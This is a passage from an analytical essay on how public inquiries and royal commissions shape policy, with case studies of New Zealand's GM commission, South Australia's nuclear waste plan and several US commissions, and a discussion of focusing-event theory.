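The limit has survived several changes of government. Parliament has updated the Act only once, according to PoliticsHome, and kept the 14-day limit. But for most of that time scientists had no practical reason to want it changed. In 2016 two teams reported keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for almost two weeks, and laboratories now destroy embryos on day 14 because the law requires it.

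Scientists who want a longer limit say it would help them understand miscarriage and congenital disorders, since they know relatively little about human development after the second week. BioEdge reports one bioethicist's proposal for a 28-day limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies ethics in biology and medicine, says the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority has also recommended an extension. French law may change too, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next revision of the country's bioethics law could mean for embryo research.

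The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began reviewing the 14-day rule in early 2025. It published two interim papers that November and planned to issue its final report in the summer of 2026, but later postponed it to the autumn. *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes a broader consultation than Warnock's. About 200 people would take part in community conversations, many of them from groups that rarely feature in medical research. Another 100 to 110, recruited to reflect the population, would attend a "Citizens' Summit" to learn about and discuss the subject over several sessions. They would not vote on the rule. The council plans to present the government with several options and their consequences, without arguing for any one of them.

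This gives the public a larger part than it had in 1984 and leaves the value judgement to elected politicians. But it also means ministers will not receive a single proposal with 16 signatures, like the one supporters of research defended after 1984.

Any extension would also revive the prediction, made by the three opponents of research in their dissent, that the time limit would erode. The limit held for four decades, but it barely restricted scientists until they could keep embryos alive long enough to reach it, and the pressure to move it then grew. Supporters of an extension can reply that changing a law openly, after a long public review, is different from letting it erode. They would still need to explain why the new limit should hold when scientists reach it too.

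## What happens after the report

The Warnock Committee's main proposals took six years to become law but changed little in that time. Other reports lose much of their content before a law is passed, or never lead to one.

The government usually begins by publishing a response that lists the recommendations it accepts. Officials work out the details and instruct the lawyers who draft the bill. Ministers then have to find enough votes, and if the bill passes, an agency has to apply the law. Somebody should also check a few years later whether the agency has applied it, but the commission has dissolved by then and often nobody else is responsible for checking.

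Advice can fail at any of these stages. Instead of rejecting a recommendation they dislike, ministers can accept it "in principle", which commits them to its aim but not to doing what the commissioners asked. Drafters may narrow it, or a party whose votes the government needs may refuse to support it. In New Zealand, a commission's advice on genetically modified crops ran into most of these problems. In South Australia, a plan to store other countries' nuclear waste collapsed before anyone had drafted a bill to carry it out.

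### A middle course on genetic modification

New Zealand depends heavily on food exports, and its exporters rely on a "clean green" image, so genetically modified crops could have helped its farmers or damaged their sales. In 2000 Helen Clark's Labour-led government appointed a four-member commission chaired by the retired chief justice Sir Thomas Eichelbaum. It asked the commission to examine the country's options for dealing with genetic modification and any changes needed in its laws and institutions.

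The Royal Commission on Genetic Modification (2001) held 15 public meetings, a youth forum, and 28 workshops and 12 hui (gatherings) with Māori. It heard nearly 300 witnesses in 13 weeks of formal hearings and received more than 10,000 written submissions from the public. Most people who spoke at the public meetings or sent submissions opposed any general release of GM organisms, especially in food. They were more open to medical uses and laboratory research.

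The commissioners saw that the participants had chosen themselves, a problem that would also trouble Britain's "GM Nation?" debate two years later. They also suspected that supporters of the technology had felt uncomfortable speaking at some meetings. So they paid for an independent opinion survey, which found more balanced views. They added that they had not been asked to run a referendum.

The commissioners called their conclusion "preserving opportunities". They rejected a country free of all GM material, because diabetics would lose their insulin and scientists would emigrate. They also rejected unrestricted use, although no submitter had asked for it. Because only the first of these positions had real support, their middle course looked more like a compromise than it was. According to NutraIngredients' *NZ goes forward on GMOs* (2001), the report elated the biotechnology industry and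 dismayed opponents of GM.

In *Review of the Forty-Nine Recommendations of the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*, McGuinness, Versteeg and White (2008) similarly complain that the government had asked for the country's options, but the commissioners described only one in any detail, in six pages near the end of their report.

The commissioners thought the existing system worked well enough for research, food and medicine. The Environmental Risk Management Authority approved or refused each new organism case by case. For crops they wanted changes, including a new category called conditional release, because the law only let the Authority keep an organism in containment or release it without any controls. Under conditional release, the Authority could, for example, keep GM kiwifruit out of a district where its pollen might reach the ordinary kiwifruit that growers sold in Europe as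 GM-free.

They also wanted the environment minister to take over the decision on the first GM crop. They called this a "watershed decision", because afterwards New Zealand would no longer be free of such crops.

Finally, the commissioners proposed a national biotechnology strategy and two new institutions. A Bioethics Council, also called Toi te Taiao, would advise on ethical, cultural and spiritual questions that the regulator could hardly settle case by case. A Parliamentary Commissioner on Biotechnology, independent of ministers, would have audited the regulators and reported publicly to Parliament, so that oversight continued after the inquiry ended.

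### The moratorium and the 2002 election

Clark called the report "balanced and thorough" when she released it in July 2001, according to Scoop's *Report of the Royal Commission on GM* (2001). Officials from more than a dozen agencies then reviewed it, and the government announced its main decisions on 30 October. Scoop's *Summary of key Government decisions* (2001) reproduces them. Ministers accepted the overall strategy, the Bioethics Council and the biotechnology strategy. They refused to create the Parliamentary Commissioner, saying the role did not meet the criteria for such an office.

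They also added a two-year moratorium, which the commissioners had not recommended. During that time nobody could apply to release a GM organism, except in emergencies and for some medical and veterinary uses. The government said it needed the time for research, changes to the law and economic analysis.

The moratorium also let ministers put off the hardest practical question, how GM farms and other farms could operate side by side. The commissioners had made six recommendations on this, and officials advised accepting five. But no releases were possible for two years, so ministers did not need to settle the matter immediately, according to the Cabinet paper that McGuinness and colleagues quote. Ministers told officials to explore it "as far as is practicable".

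The Green Party wanted the moratorium to continue and said it would not support a government that let it lapse. Less than three weeks before the July 2002 general election, the journalist Nicky Hager published *Seeds of Distrust*. He alleged that in late 2000, while the commission was at work, ministers had learned of GM contamination in imported sweetcorn seed and let the crop grow without telling the public. Clark denied any cover-up, and her government said the tests had not reliably shown contamination.

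Labour won the most seats but not a majority, and formed a government with the support of United Future, a small centrist party, instead of the Greens. The moratorium expired in October 2003. The commission had given Labour a defensible position between the Greens and the biotechnology companies. But it could not keep the subject out of the campaign, because the sweetcorn dispute was mostly about whether ministers would tell the truth when something went wrong, and a report could not reassure voters about that.

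### Twenty recommendations out of 49

For several years nobody outside government seems to have checked whether the government had followed the advice. McGuinness and colleagues, who worked for a sustainability think tank, began writing to government agencies in 2006 because they could find little public information on progress. They concluded that the government had implemented 20 of the 49 recommendations fully, 12 partly and 17 not at all.

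| Recommendation | Position in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Simpler approval for low-risk laboratory work | In law since 2003 |
| Conditional release | In law since 2003 |
| Minister to decide on the first GM crop | No minister had ever taken over an application |
| Rules to let GM and other farms coexist | Not in place |
| Bioethics Council | At work since 2002, but its reports had received no government response |
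| Parliamentary Commissioner on Biotechnology | Refused |
| National biotechnology strategy | Published in 2003 |

McGuinness and colleagues scored strictly, counting anything short of complete execution as partial, and they make clear that they have doubts about GM crops. The differences between topics are more revealing than the totals. The government had adopted the advice that scientists and officials found useful, but left most of the advice on GM crops, which divided the public. All of the first 11 recommendations, which mostly concerned laboratory research, counted as fully implemented, though some had required no new action because officials were already doing what the commissioners asked. Of the ten recommendations that the authors linked to the first GM crop, the government had fully implemented only two.

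One recommendation shows how a government can agree with advice and do nothing new. The commissioners wanted the regulator to require research on soil and ecosystems before approving the release of any GM crop. The government agreed with the "intent" and noted that applicants already had to supply data on likely effects. McGuinness and colleagues reasonably replied that one applicant's data about one crop is different from research into how GM crops in general might affect New Zealand's soils.

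Another recommendation achieved little even though the government followed it exactly. The commissioners wanted the minister to be able to take over a decision on the grounds of its cultural, ethical or spiritual effects. Parliament added these grounds to the law in 2003, but neither the minister nor the regulator had to give those effects any weight when deciding whether to approve an application.

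The plan for a watershed decision also had a gap. AgResearch, a state-owned research institute, had approval for field tests of cows with a human gene. McGuinness and colleagues argued that, because milk is not an organism, the institute could export it while the cows were officially still in a field test and never apply for a release. A safeguard that takes effect only on release would not cover this. The commissioners had written the safeguard for crops, but a company could presumably do something similar with a plant grown for a drug or an oil.

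The new institutions did not last. An official review in 2005 found that the public had come to trust the Bioethics Council, but a National-led government abolished it in 2009.

### The Gene Technology Bill

No farmer has grown a GM crop commercially in New Zealand. In December 2024 a coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First introduced the Gene Technology Bill to loosen the rules. The science minister, Judith Collins, said it would end a "near 30-year ban" on gene technology outside the laboratory, according to Scoop's *Gene Technology Bill Passes First Reading*. The regulator has had the power to approve releases since the 1990s, except during the two-year moratorium, so "ban" is not quite accurate. But the rules and the politics have been discouraging enough to have much the same effect.

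About 15,000 people made submissions on the bill, and most opposed it. The parliamentary health committee delayed its report from July 2025 to August and then to October, according to RNZ's *Gene technology bill delayed again; PM says 'it's complicated'* (2025). The committee recommended that the bill go ahead with changes. But New Zealand First, though part of the government, joined Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori in withholding support, according to McGregor's *Divided over DNA*. National and ACT do not have a majority without New Zealand First.

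RNZ's *Political parties negotiate controversial Gene Technology Bill, as progress stalls* (2026) sets out where the parties stood in May 2026. New Zealand First wanted stronger protection for health and the environment. ACT supported looser rules but objected to a Māori advisory committee the bill would create. Labour agreed that the law was out of date but complained that the bill grouped medical research and industrial fermentation with much riskier outdoor uses. National had reportedly been negotiating with Labour as well as its own partners. The New Zealand Parliament's progress page, *Gene Technology Bill* (2026), showed the bill still waiting for its second reading in early August, with a general election due in November. If it has not passed by then, the next Parliament will have to vote to revive it.

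These arguments are very similar to those the commissioners heard in 2000 and 2001. AgScience's *Political parties take different positions on Gene Technology bill* reports that New Zealand First wants to protect the country's "pre-eminent position in markets" as a "GE Free Nation" (GE means genetically engineered). The kiwifruit growers had argued much the same. In its objection, Labour draws the same distinction the commissioners did between medicine and research on one side and crops on the other. Baal complains in *Gene tech law rewrite has a gaping ethics gap* that the bill provides no body to consider ethical questions, as the Bioethics Council did. Shane Reti, then science minister, told the committee in March 2025 that environmental ethics was "not part of my current thinking".

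The commission settled some questions but only postponed the decision on GM crops. GM medicines and contained research now cause little political trouble in New Zealand, and the system of case-by-case approval has survived several changes of government.

Postponement was a reasonable choice in 2001. The commissioners could not predict what foreign shoppers would accept, and a country that waits can still allow GM crops later but may be unable to remove them all once they are released. Waiting held back researchers and farmers who might have benefited, but it was the easier mistake to correct, in Collingridge's sense. However, the commissioners had expected the government to use the time to work out how different kinds of farm could coexist. Ministers treated the absence of GM crops as a reason not to finish that work, and without it nobody could easily approve a GM crop. Much of the old argument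 was therefore still unresolved when Parliament began again in 2024.

### South Australia's nuclear waste plan

South Australia mines uranium, and in 2015 its Labor premier, Jay Weatherill, set up the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission to examine whether the state should also process uranium, generate nuclear power or store waste. He appointed Kevin Scarce, a former governor of the state and retired naval officer, to lead it.

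Scarce reported in May 2016. According to Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, Scarce rejected almost every proposal on economic grounds. The exception was a plan to import 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste and 390,000 cubic metres of intermediate-level waste from other countries, for a fee. Green, who edits an anti-nuclear newsletter, accuses the commission of a strong pro-nuclear bias in its membership. A commission that only wanted to promote the industry would probably have recommended more of the proposals, but this doesn't show that its advice on waste was sound.

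That advice depended on economic modelling. According to Green Career's *Jury votes down nuclear dump*, the commission predicted revenue of 257 billion Australian dollars over 120 years and income of 100 billion after costs. If all the revenue had come from the high-level waste, customers would have had to pay about 1.9 million dollars a tonne, and there was no established market to show whether they would. If they had paid about 40% less and costs had stayed the same, there would have been no surplus. Much of the money would also have arrived many decades later, making it worth far less than the same sum today.

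The forecast could still be right, since a country with nowhere to put its waste might well pay a great deal to be rid of it. But South Australia would have had to spend heavily before it knew whether the forecast was right, and it could not easily have sent the waste back if the customers stopped paying.

### The citizens' jury

Weatherill responded to the report by first consulting the public rather than drafting a bill. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* describes three stages. A citizens' jury of 50 people read the report and decided which parts everyone needed to discuss. The government then held more than 200 public sessions around the state. Finally, a second jury of about 350 people considered under what circumstances, "if any", South Australia could pursue the storage and disposal of foreign waste.

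Those two words encouraged the jurors to consider refusing, unlike the phrase "policies and safeguards" in the Warnock and Canadian terms of reference.

The second jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November 2016 and heard more than 100 witnesses, including economists, safety experts, industry specialists and Aboriginal representatives, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. Two-thirds of the jurors did not want the state to pursue the plan under any circumstances. The New Daily's *SA citizen's jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016) lists their concerns as the economics, trust, safety and a lack of consent, particularly from Aboriginal elders. According to InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016), the jurors' report also showed a lack of faith in the commission's whole concept.

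The verdict may not have matched public opinion. *LOUD AND CLEAR*, a document by opponents of the plan, says public support stayed at 48–49% despite the government's publicity campaign. Perhaps the jurors became more sceptical as they learned more. World Nuclear News, which the nuclear industry runs, suggests instead that the supposedly random selection favoured people who had opted in. Almost any citizens' jury has this weakness, since nobody can force people to give up three weekends. People who already disliked the plan may have been keener to volunteer, but that effect would have to be very large to turn an even split into a two-thirds majority against, so some of the opposition probably came from what the jurors heard.

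newDemocracy's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Engagement*, a page by the foundation that organised the jury, called the result a "gateway decision" on whether the public broadly consented to going further. Weatherill did not accept at first that the gate had closed. He said he had to consider all community views, and he proposed a state-wide referendum and a veto for the Aboriginal community at any chosen site.

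By then the opposition Liberals, who had let the inquiry run without committing themselves, had turned against the plan. Their leader, Steven Marshall, declared it dead within about a week of the verdict. According to linksunten's *Is South Australia's nuclear dumping plan dead?*, a repost on an activist website, the government needed four more votes in the upper house to hold a referendum. These had to come from the Liberals or the smaller parties, and it had the support of neither. The repost also quotes the head of the state's main business group as saying that "between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead". In 2017 Weatherill said that Labor would not proceed.

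### Trust, consent and follow-up

In both places people distrusted the politicians behind the inquiry as well as the technology. Weatherill had appointed the commission, paid for the publicity and asked the jury for its verdict, so a juror who doubted his motives had reason to doubt the forecast too. An independent check of the modelling, commissioned jointly with the Liberals before the jury met, might have helped, though it would not have satisfied jurors who objected to the plan on principle.

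Consent from Indigenous people was a different problem. Britain tested nuclear weapons in South Australia in the 1950s and 1960s and contaminated Aboriginal land, so many Aboriginal people had good reason to distrust official assurances about radioactivity. Weatherill offered Aboriginal people a veto only after the commission had recommended the plan and a jury had rejected it. By contrast, Thomas Berger visited every community along the Mackenzie Valley before writing his recommendations. New Zealand's commissioners also consulted Māori early, and the regulator later adopted their proposal for a Māori member on each committee that approves low-risk laboratory work. Later politicians can still try to reduce the role this gave Māori, and ACT's objection to a Māori advisory committee is now one of the obstacles to the new bill.

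Opposition parties matter most when a plan will take decades to produce benefits. No customer would sign a long contract for waste disposal with a state whose next government might cancel it. Marshall had not helped write the commission's terms or choose its head, so he could drop the plan without contradicting himself. Dropping it would have been more awkward if both parties had appointed the commission, but he might have done so anyway, with an election due in early 2018 and a jury verdict to quote.

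Naming a body to carry out the advice also helps, but less than one might expect. New Zealand's commissioners told the agriculture ministry to write the rules on separating GM crops from others, but the ministry never had to finish them because the Cabinet had postponed the issue. The Bioethics Council had members, a budget and a good reputation, but the government could leave its reports unanswered. Most of the recommendations that became law gave new powers or simpler procedures to an existing regulator. A commission that wants its harder proposals to survive should probably ask for a legal deadline for the work and a duty on ministers to reply in public when it falls due.

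## How often inquiries change policy, and whether that takes a disaster

New Zealand's government followed part of its commission's advice, while South Australia's gave up on the plan its commission had recommended. Two cases can't show which result is more typical. Counting how many recommendations governments adopted across many inquiries could help, but the existing counts are less informative than they look.

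### Counting recommendations

The largest recent count comes from the Thirlwall Inquiry, which the British government set up after a court convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse, of murdering babies at a hospital in Chester. The inquiry's *30 Inquiries in 30 years examined* reports that the chair's lawyers reviewed thirty healthcare inquiries from the past thirty years to find out what they had achieved. The Institute for Government, which puts the number of inquiries at 29, reports that 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations had been adopted, or about one in five.

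The true figure is probably higher. The Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) explains that the lawyers marked a recommendation in green only if they found public evidence that it had been implemented. They left the space blank if ministers had rejected it, the work was unfinished or they could find too little evidence, so a hospital that made a change without publicising it looks the same as one that refused. The *Solicitors Journal* reports that some inquiry participants thought the record was considerably better than the table showed. In February 2026 the inquiry published a new version of the table with notes on implementation from the health department and NHS England.

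The Institute for Government looked at British inquiries of all kinds in 2017. Shepheard, in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, called their record "patchy". According to a press release on Wired-Gov, the institute credited inquiries with important changes such as gun control after the Dunblane school shooting and a new rail accident investigator after two train crashes. But it could not give a reliable adoption rate because hardly anyone had checked. According to Warwick (2024), in *A review of the House of Lords Select Committee Report*, parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990.

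The Lords committee that examined the Inquiries Act in 2024 thought inquiries failed mainly because "there is no obligation on government to act" (quoted in Local Government Lawyer). Ministers don't have to explain why they refuse. The government accepted six of the committee's nine recommendations, according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2025), which added that implementation remained a problem.

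Hostile ministers are only part of the reason inquiries fail to change policy. Alastair Stark, a political scientist at the University of Queensland, told the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee that recommendations often "simply wither on the vine" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). Public bodies are busy and short of money, and their objectives may have little to do with what an inquiry asked for.

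### Why adoption rates mislead

The main problems with these rates would remain even with better records. The rates give every recommendation the same weight, though some matter far more than others. If an inquiry into hospital deaths makes 45 recommendations about forms and training and five about who investigates complaints, a government can adopt the first 45, or 90% of the total, and still let hospitals investigate complaints against themselves.

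A high adoption rate also proves little if ministers appointed the inquiry to recommend what they already planned. The rate may also be high because cautious commissioners asked for very little. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) cites the argument that the government becomes a silent member of the negotiations, because commissioners consider what it will accept.

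This bias can also work in the other direction. Ministers tend to give inquiries the problems they can't settle themselves, and advice on those problems is harder to carry out, so comparing adoption rates between inquiries and ordinary government reviews would be unfair to the inquiries.

Finally, nobody can know what a government would have done without the inquiry. Goodwin and colleagues note that inquiries often take so long that other people have dealt with many of the issues before the report appears. If ministers then accept a recommendation to do what a hospital is already doing, the recommendation still counts as a success. A change in the law may have had other causes, as Britain's rules on releasing engineered organisms did. An inquiry can also have a large effect that isn't counted, for instance by persuading a company to withdraw a plan before anyone has to reject it.

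### What comparisons of cases have found

A count also can't explain why one report succeeds and another fails, so most scholars study a few cases closely. *Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change* (Johns and Inwood, 2014) collects studies of ten landmark Canadian inquiries. The contributors examined what part commissions play in changing policy, as the abstract of one chapter, *The Goudge Inquiry* (2014), sets out.

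Several of the inquiries in *Commissions of Inquiry and Policy Change* followed serious failures. The Krever inquiry examined how contaminated blood had infected thousands of patients, the Walkerton inquiry examined a fatal outbreak of E. coli in a town's water, and the Goudge inquiry examined errors in forensic pathology that had helped convict innocent people. In each case, a new law or institution followed within about a year of the final report. The Romanow commission was instead asked to advise on the future of Canada's health system, and the title of the chapter about it leaves open whether it laid the groundwork for change or missed an opportunity.

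That pattern suggests disasters help, but the book also covers the Macdonald Commission, which led to free trade without a disaster. The editors chose landmark commissions, so their cases can't show how often an ordinary one changes policy.

Stark's book *Public Inquiries, Policy Learning, and the Threat of Future Crises* (2018) has a cleverer design because it examines four inquiries into disasters where a similar emergency later tested the reforms. Stark also carried out 100 interviews with people who had run the inquiries, people who had to implement the advice, and outside experts.

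| Disaster | Main reform he traced to the inquiry | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| SARS outbreak in Ontario, 2003 | Better tracking of infectious disease | H1N1 influenza, 2009 |
| Floods in England, 2007 | A joint flood forecasting centre | Winter storms, 2013–14 |
| Bushfires in Victoria, 2009 | Clearer public warnings | Wye River fire, 2015 |
| Earthquakes in Christchurch, 2010–11 | Faster, standard building inspections | Wellington earthquake, 2016 |

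Stark concluded that the reforms had worked. For example, the Wye River fire destroyed 116 houses but killed nobody, which officials credited to the warnings and evacuation. The inquiries had also made agencies work together better, usually by putting one person or body in charge.

However, the inquiries rarely changed the values or goals behind a policy. Their staff chose to make practical proposals because these were harder to shelve, and the officials who received them approved. Many interviewees had helped write or implement the reforms, so they had some reason to think well of them, though Stark checked their views against those of outsiders. Later emergencies also differ from earlier ones in ways that interviews can't adjust for, such as the strength of the wind. Stark warned that inquiries not prompted by a traumatic event might do worse.

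Michael Mintrom, Deirdre O'Neill and Ruby O'Connor of Monash University picked three successful commissions, including one of that kind, from about 130 that Australian governments had held over fifty years, according to IPAA's *New policy influence research highlights clear lessons for practice*. The three covered Aboriginal land rights, the Victorian bushfires and child sexual abuse in institutions. In each case, a government of a different party from the one that appointed the commission either received its report or later continued its work.

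The paper attributes this success to the commissioners appealing to widely shared values, such as justice and hearing from people who had suffered, drawing on groups that were already campaigning, and writing recommendations that could be carried out. It also found, unexpectedly, that all three commissions gave detailed advice on implementation, and that the later ones gave more. The child abuse commission, for instance, called organisations back to ask what they had changed since their first hearing.

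This advice is sensible, but the study can't show that it works. All three commissions it examined succeeded, and failed commissions may have done the same things. Canada's commission on reproductive technologies, for example, also consulted thousands of people and drew up a detailed plan for a regulator. To find out what made the difference, the study needed to include some of the failed commissions among the other 127 or so.

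Australia's inquiry into Aboriginal land rights led to legislation without a sudden catastrophe, though there had been plenty of political pressure. Mintrom, O'Neill and O'Connor (2020) recount in *Royal Commissions and Policy Influence* that Gough Whitlam's Labor government appointed the judge Edward Woodward to run it in 1973, after years of Indigenous protest. Whitlam had already decided that the country should recognise Aboriginal land rights, and he asked Woodward how to do it. Woodward presented his proposals as the next step in honouring that commitment. Whitlam's government introduced a bill in October 1975 and lost office the next month, but Malcolm Fraser's conservative government passed its own version in 1976.

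There is little research on inquiries like Woodward's. Goodwin and colleagues reviewed 57 studies and concluded that scholars still don't thoroughly understand how inquiries contribute to change. Their review excluded inquiries into policy reform, so it mostly covers responses to scandals and disasters.

### Focusing events

The idea that reform needs a disaster owes much to the American political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington in the late 1970s. He wanted to know why politicians suddenly take up a subject they have ignored for years.

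Kingdon argued that three processes run mostly independently. People come to see some conditions as problems, specialists develop and debate possible policies, and politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change becomes likely when all three come together, in what he called a policy window. These windows usually close quickly, because attention moves elsewhere or politicians feel they have done enough.

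A focusing event can open the policy window by turning a condition into an urgent problem. Thomas Birkland developed this part of the theory in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm. It must also affect a particular place or group, and the public must learn of it at about the same time as policymakers. The timing matters because it leaves officials and companies no time to prepare their account of what happened.

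There is a good political reason to expect disasters to affect policy. A few organised firms usually bear the costs of a new safety rule, while the benefits are spread across millions of people who may never know it protected them. The firms therefore lobby harder than anyone else before a disaster. Afterwards, there are identifiable victims whom reporters want to interview, and a politician who opposes the rule has to explain why.

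A forward-looking inquiry has no disaster to draw attention to its subject. If the strongest form of the theory is right, and major reform requires a focusing event, commissioners who report before one will achieve little.

### Three American commissions

The United States offers a rough test, since it has appointed well-known commissions both with and without a disaster.

#### Three Mile Island

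In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened the country. Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of 12 people, including a woman who lived near the plant. John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, chaired it.

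The Kemeny Commission had subpoena power and reported in about six months. Its members blamed poor training, confusing control rooms and the attitudes of the industry and its regulator more than faulty equipment. The industry responded in December 1979 by setting up its own institute to inspect plants and improve training. In June 1980, eight months after the report, Congress tied new operating licences to emergency planning.

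But Carter rejected the Kemeny Commission's proposal to replace the regulator's five commissioners with a single administrator, and strengthened their chair's powers instead. The Kemeny Commission's members had also considered a pause in building new reactors, but no version won a majority.

A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators there made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged the company to send out clearer instructions, but these had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened. Focusing-event theory would predict this delay, because the people who received the warning had all the information they needed but no public pressure to act on it.

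#### The attacks of September 11

Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, after victims' families campaigned for an inquiry, which President George W. Bush at first resisted. Its five Republicans and five Democrats published a unanimous report with 41 recommendations in July 2004. The main ones were to create a national intelligence director with authority over the separate agencies, and a national centre to bring together intelligence on terrorism. In December 2004, Bush signed a law creating both.

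The new director had less control over budgets and staff than the commissioners wanted. Congress also largely ignored their advice to reform its own oversight of intelligence, because committee chairs would have lost power.

After their official work ended, the commissioners raised private money, gave speeches and lobbied with the families. In December 2005 they graded the government on each recommendation, with grades including one A-minus, 12 Ds and five Fs. Stark told the Lords committee that this commission was one of the best examples of members continuing to argue for a report after their inquiry closes. In 2007 Congress passed a second law to carry out more of the recommendations.

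#### Intelligence after the Cold War

Congress set up the Aspin–Brown Commission in 1994 to decide what America's intelligence agencies were for now that the Soviet Union had gone. It had 17 members and was chaired by Les Aspin until his death in 1995, and then by Harold Brown, both former defence secretaries.

The commission was partly a response to the FBI's recent arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow and betrayed agents whom the Soviets then executed. But this was a scandal inside the intelligence world and did not make most voters feel unsafe. Some supporters also hoped the commission would protect the agencies from deep budget cuts.

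The members reported in March 1996. They rejected creating a new national intelligence director and proposed giving the existing head of the CIA two deputies and more influence over the other agencies. They also wanted the government to publish the total intelligence budget. In October Congress created one new deputy post to coordinate the agencies, and some assistant posts, but left the defence secretary in control of most intelligence spending. The government published the budget total for two years, the first time in response to a lawsuit, and then stopped.

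| Commission | From report to main law | Adopted | Refused or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny, 1979 | 8 months | Emergency planning, better training, an industry inspection body | A single head for the regulator |
| Aspin–Brown, 1996 | 7 months | A deputy to coordinate the agencies | More control over budgets, lasting publication of the total |
| 9/11, 2004 | 5 months | A national intelligence director, a counterterrorism centre | The director's full powers, reform of congressional oversight |

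The disasters made little difference to how quickly Congress acted. A law followed each of the three commissions within eight months, partly because Congress passes an intelligence or nuclear funding bill in most years and can attach a reform to it. The disasters had more effect on the size of the change. After September 11, Congress reorganised the top of the intelligence system over the objections of the Pentagon's allies, who had protected most of the Pentagon's power in 1996.

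The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Aspin–Brown members asked for less. But they may have done so because they knew how little Congress would accept, and a larger sample supports the same conclusion. Amy Zegart, a political scientist, examined a dozen studies from 1991 to 2001 that called for intelligence or counterterrorism reform. She found that the government fully implemented only about a tenth of their 340 recommendations on intelligence and took no action on nearly four-fifths. Her count has the usual weaknesses, but they are not enough to account for such a low rate.

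### When a disaster isn't enough

Disasters often fail to bring reform. In 2009, a fire at Lakanal House, a London tower block, killed six people. The Institute for Government cites a House of Lords finding that the Grenfell Tower fire might not have happened if the government had dealt with the problems identified at the 2013 Lakanal inquest. The Institute makes a similar point about the deaths of children at a Bristol hospital and the later deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire.

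Birkland found that one reason disasters fail to change policy is that no organised group is pressing politicians to adopt specific proposals. American earthquakes tended to advance safety policy because seismologists and engineers already had proposals and were organised enough to press for them. Hurricanes did as much damage, but no comparable group argued for better building or planning, so Congress mostly discussed relief money.

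A slow inquiry can also report too late to use the opportunity for change that the disaster created. Britain had five prime ministers and seven secretaries of state in the responsible department during the seven years of the Grenfell inquiry. The Bichard Inquiry, set up after a school caretaker murdered two girls in Soham, took eight months in 2004 and led to a new system of criminal record checks. The Institute for Government considers it one of Britain's most effective inquiries.

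### Plans made in advance

An early inquiry could avoid this problem by finishing before the window opens. Kingdon thought policies rarely begin with the crisis that gets them adopted. Specialists spend years refining proposals and getting others used to them, then attach them to whatever problem politicians are worried about. On this view, a report that nobody acts on for five years may still influence policy later.

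The Hart–Rudman Commission is the best American example of an inquiry whose advice was followed only after a disaster. The Defense Department chartered it in 1998 to study national security in the new century. In early 2001 its members warned of a major attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. A congressman introduced a bill based on the proposal in March, but Congress did not pass it. In November 2002, 14 months after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed a law creating a Department of Homeland Security that included all four agencies and many others.

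The plan had not persuaded Congress by itself, so supporters of focusing-event theory can also cite this case. Bush also resisted a new department for months after the attacks. But when he and Congress wanted a large reorganisation, part of the design was ready. Critics later complained that the disaster agency had suffered inside a department preoccupied with terrorism. Drawing up a plan in advance at least gives critics time to examine it before legislators are in a hurry, though this can't help much if politicians then add to the plan in a rush.

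The idea of a national intelligence director was even older. The chairs of both congressional intelligence committees proposed one in 1992, and the Aspin–Brown commission considered and rejected the idea in 1996. Congress later adopted a plan that this earlier commission had advised against. An inquiry can improve the options legislators have in a crisis without controlling which one they choose.

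### What each view predicts

The strong version of focusing-event theory predicts that reports published before a serious harm will lead to small policy changes or none. It also predicts that large reforms will come soon after a disaster, whether or not anyone had studied the subject beforehand, and will deal mainly with the kind of harm that has just occurred.

The Warnock, Macdonald and Woodward reports all led to major laws without a disaster. In each case, something else created the opportunity, such as a newly elected prime minister who needed an economic policy or a vote that threatened to ban scientists' research. Politicians can often see an election or a vote coming, so commissioners can time their reports to one rather than wait for a disaster.

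If early inquiries influence policy, later laws should contain recognisable parts of their reports. Countries that had held an inquiry should also respond to a disaster faster, or with better-designed rules, than similar countries that had not. The Department of Homeland Security fits the first prediction well, but Aspin–Brown fits it badly. Nobody seems to have tested the second prediction systematically, which would be hard because governments that appoint early inquiries are probably better prepared in other ways.

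All these cases are compatible with the weaker version of focusing-event theory, in which a disaster makes reform much more likely but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Kingdon's own view was close to this. On this view, an early inquiry has two chances to influence the law, first when it reports and again if something goes wrong later.

A disaster can give an ignored plan a second chance only if the plan is still usable. The Hart–Rudman commission's plan was only seven months old on September 11. A plan for a technology that changes every year would go out of date much sooner than one for moving the Coast Guard, and a temporary commission would have no staff left to revise it. The 9/11 commissioners kept working with donated money, but they had a famous report and the support of bereaved families. A commission that reports before any disaster can't count on either, so it would need to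 name an existing body to keep its plan up to date.

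## Commissions and committees on AI outside Australia

Since 2018 several governments and legislatures have asked outsiders for advice on AI. Two American bodies had the clearest effect on the law, and neither was a response to a disaster. Congress created one, a national commission on AI and defence. California's governor asked the other, a group of academics, for help after he vetoed a safety bill.

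### The National Security Commission on AI

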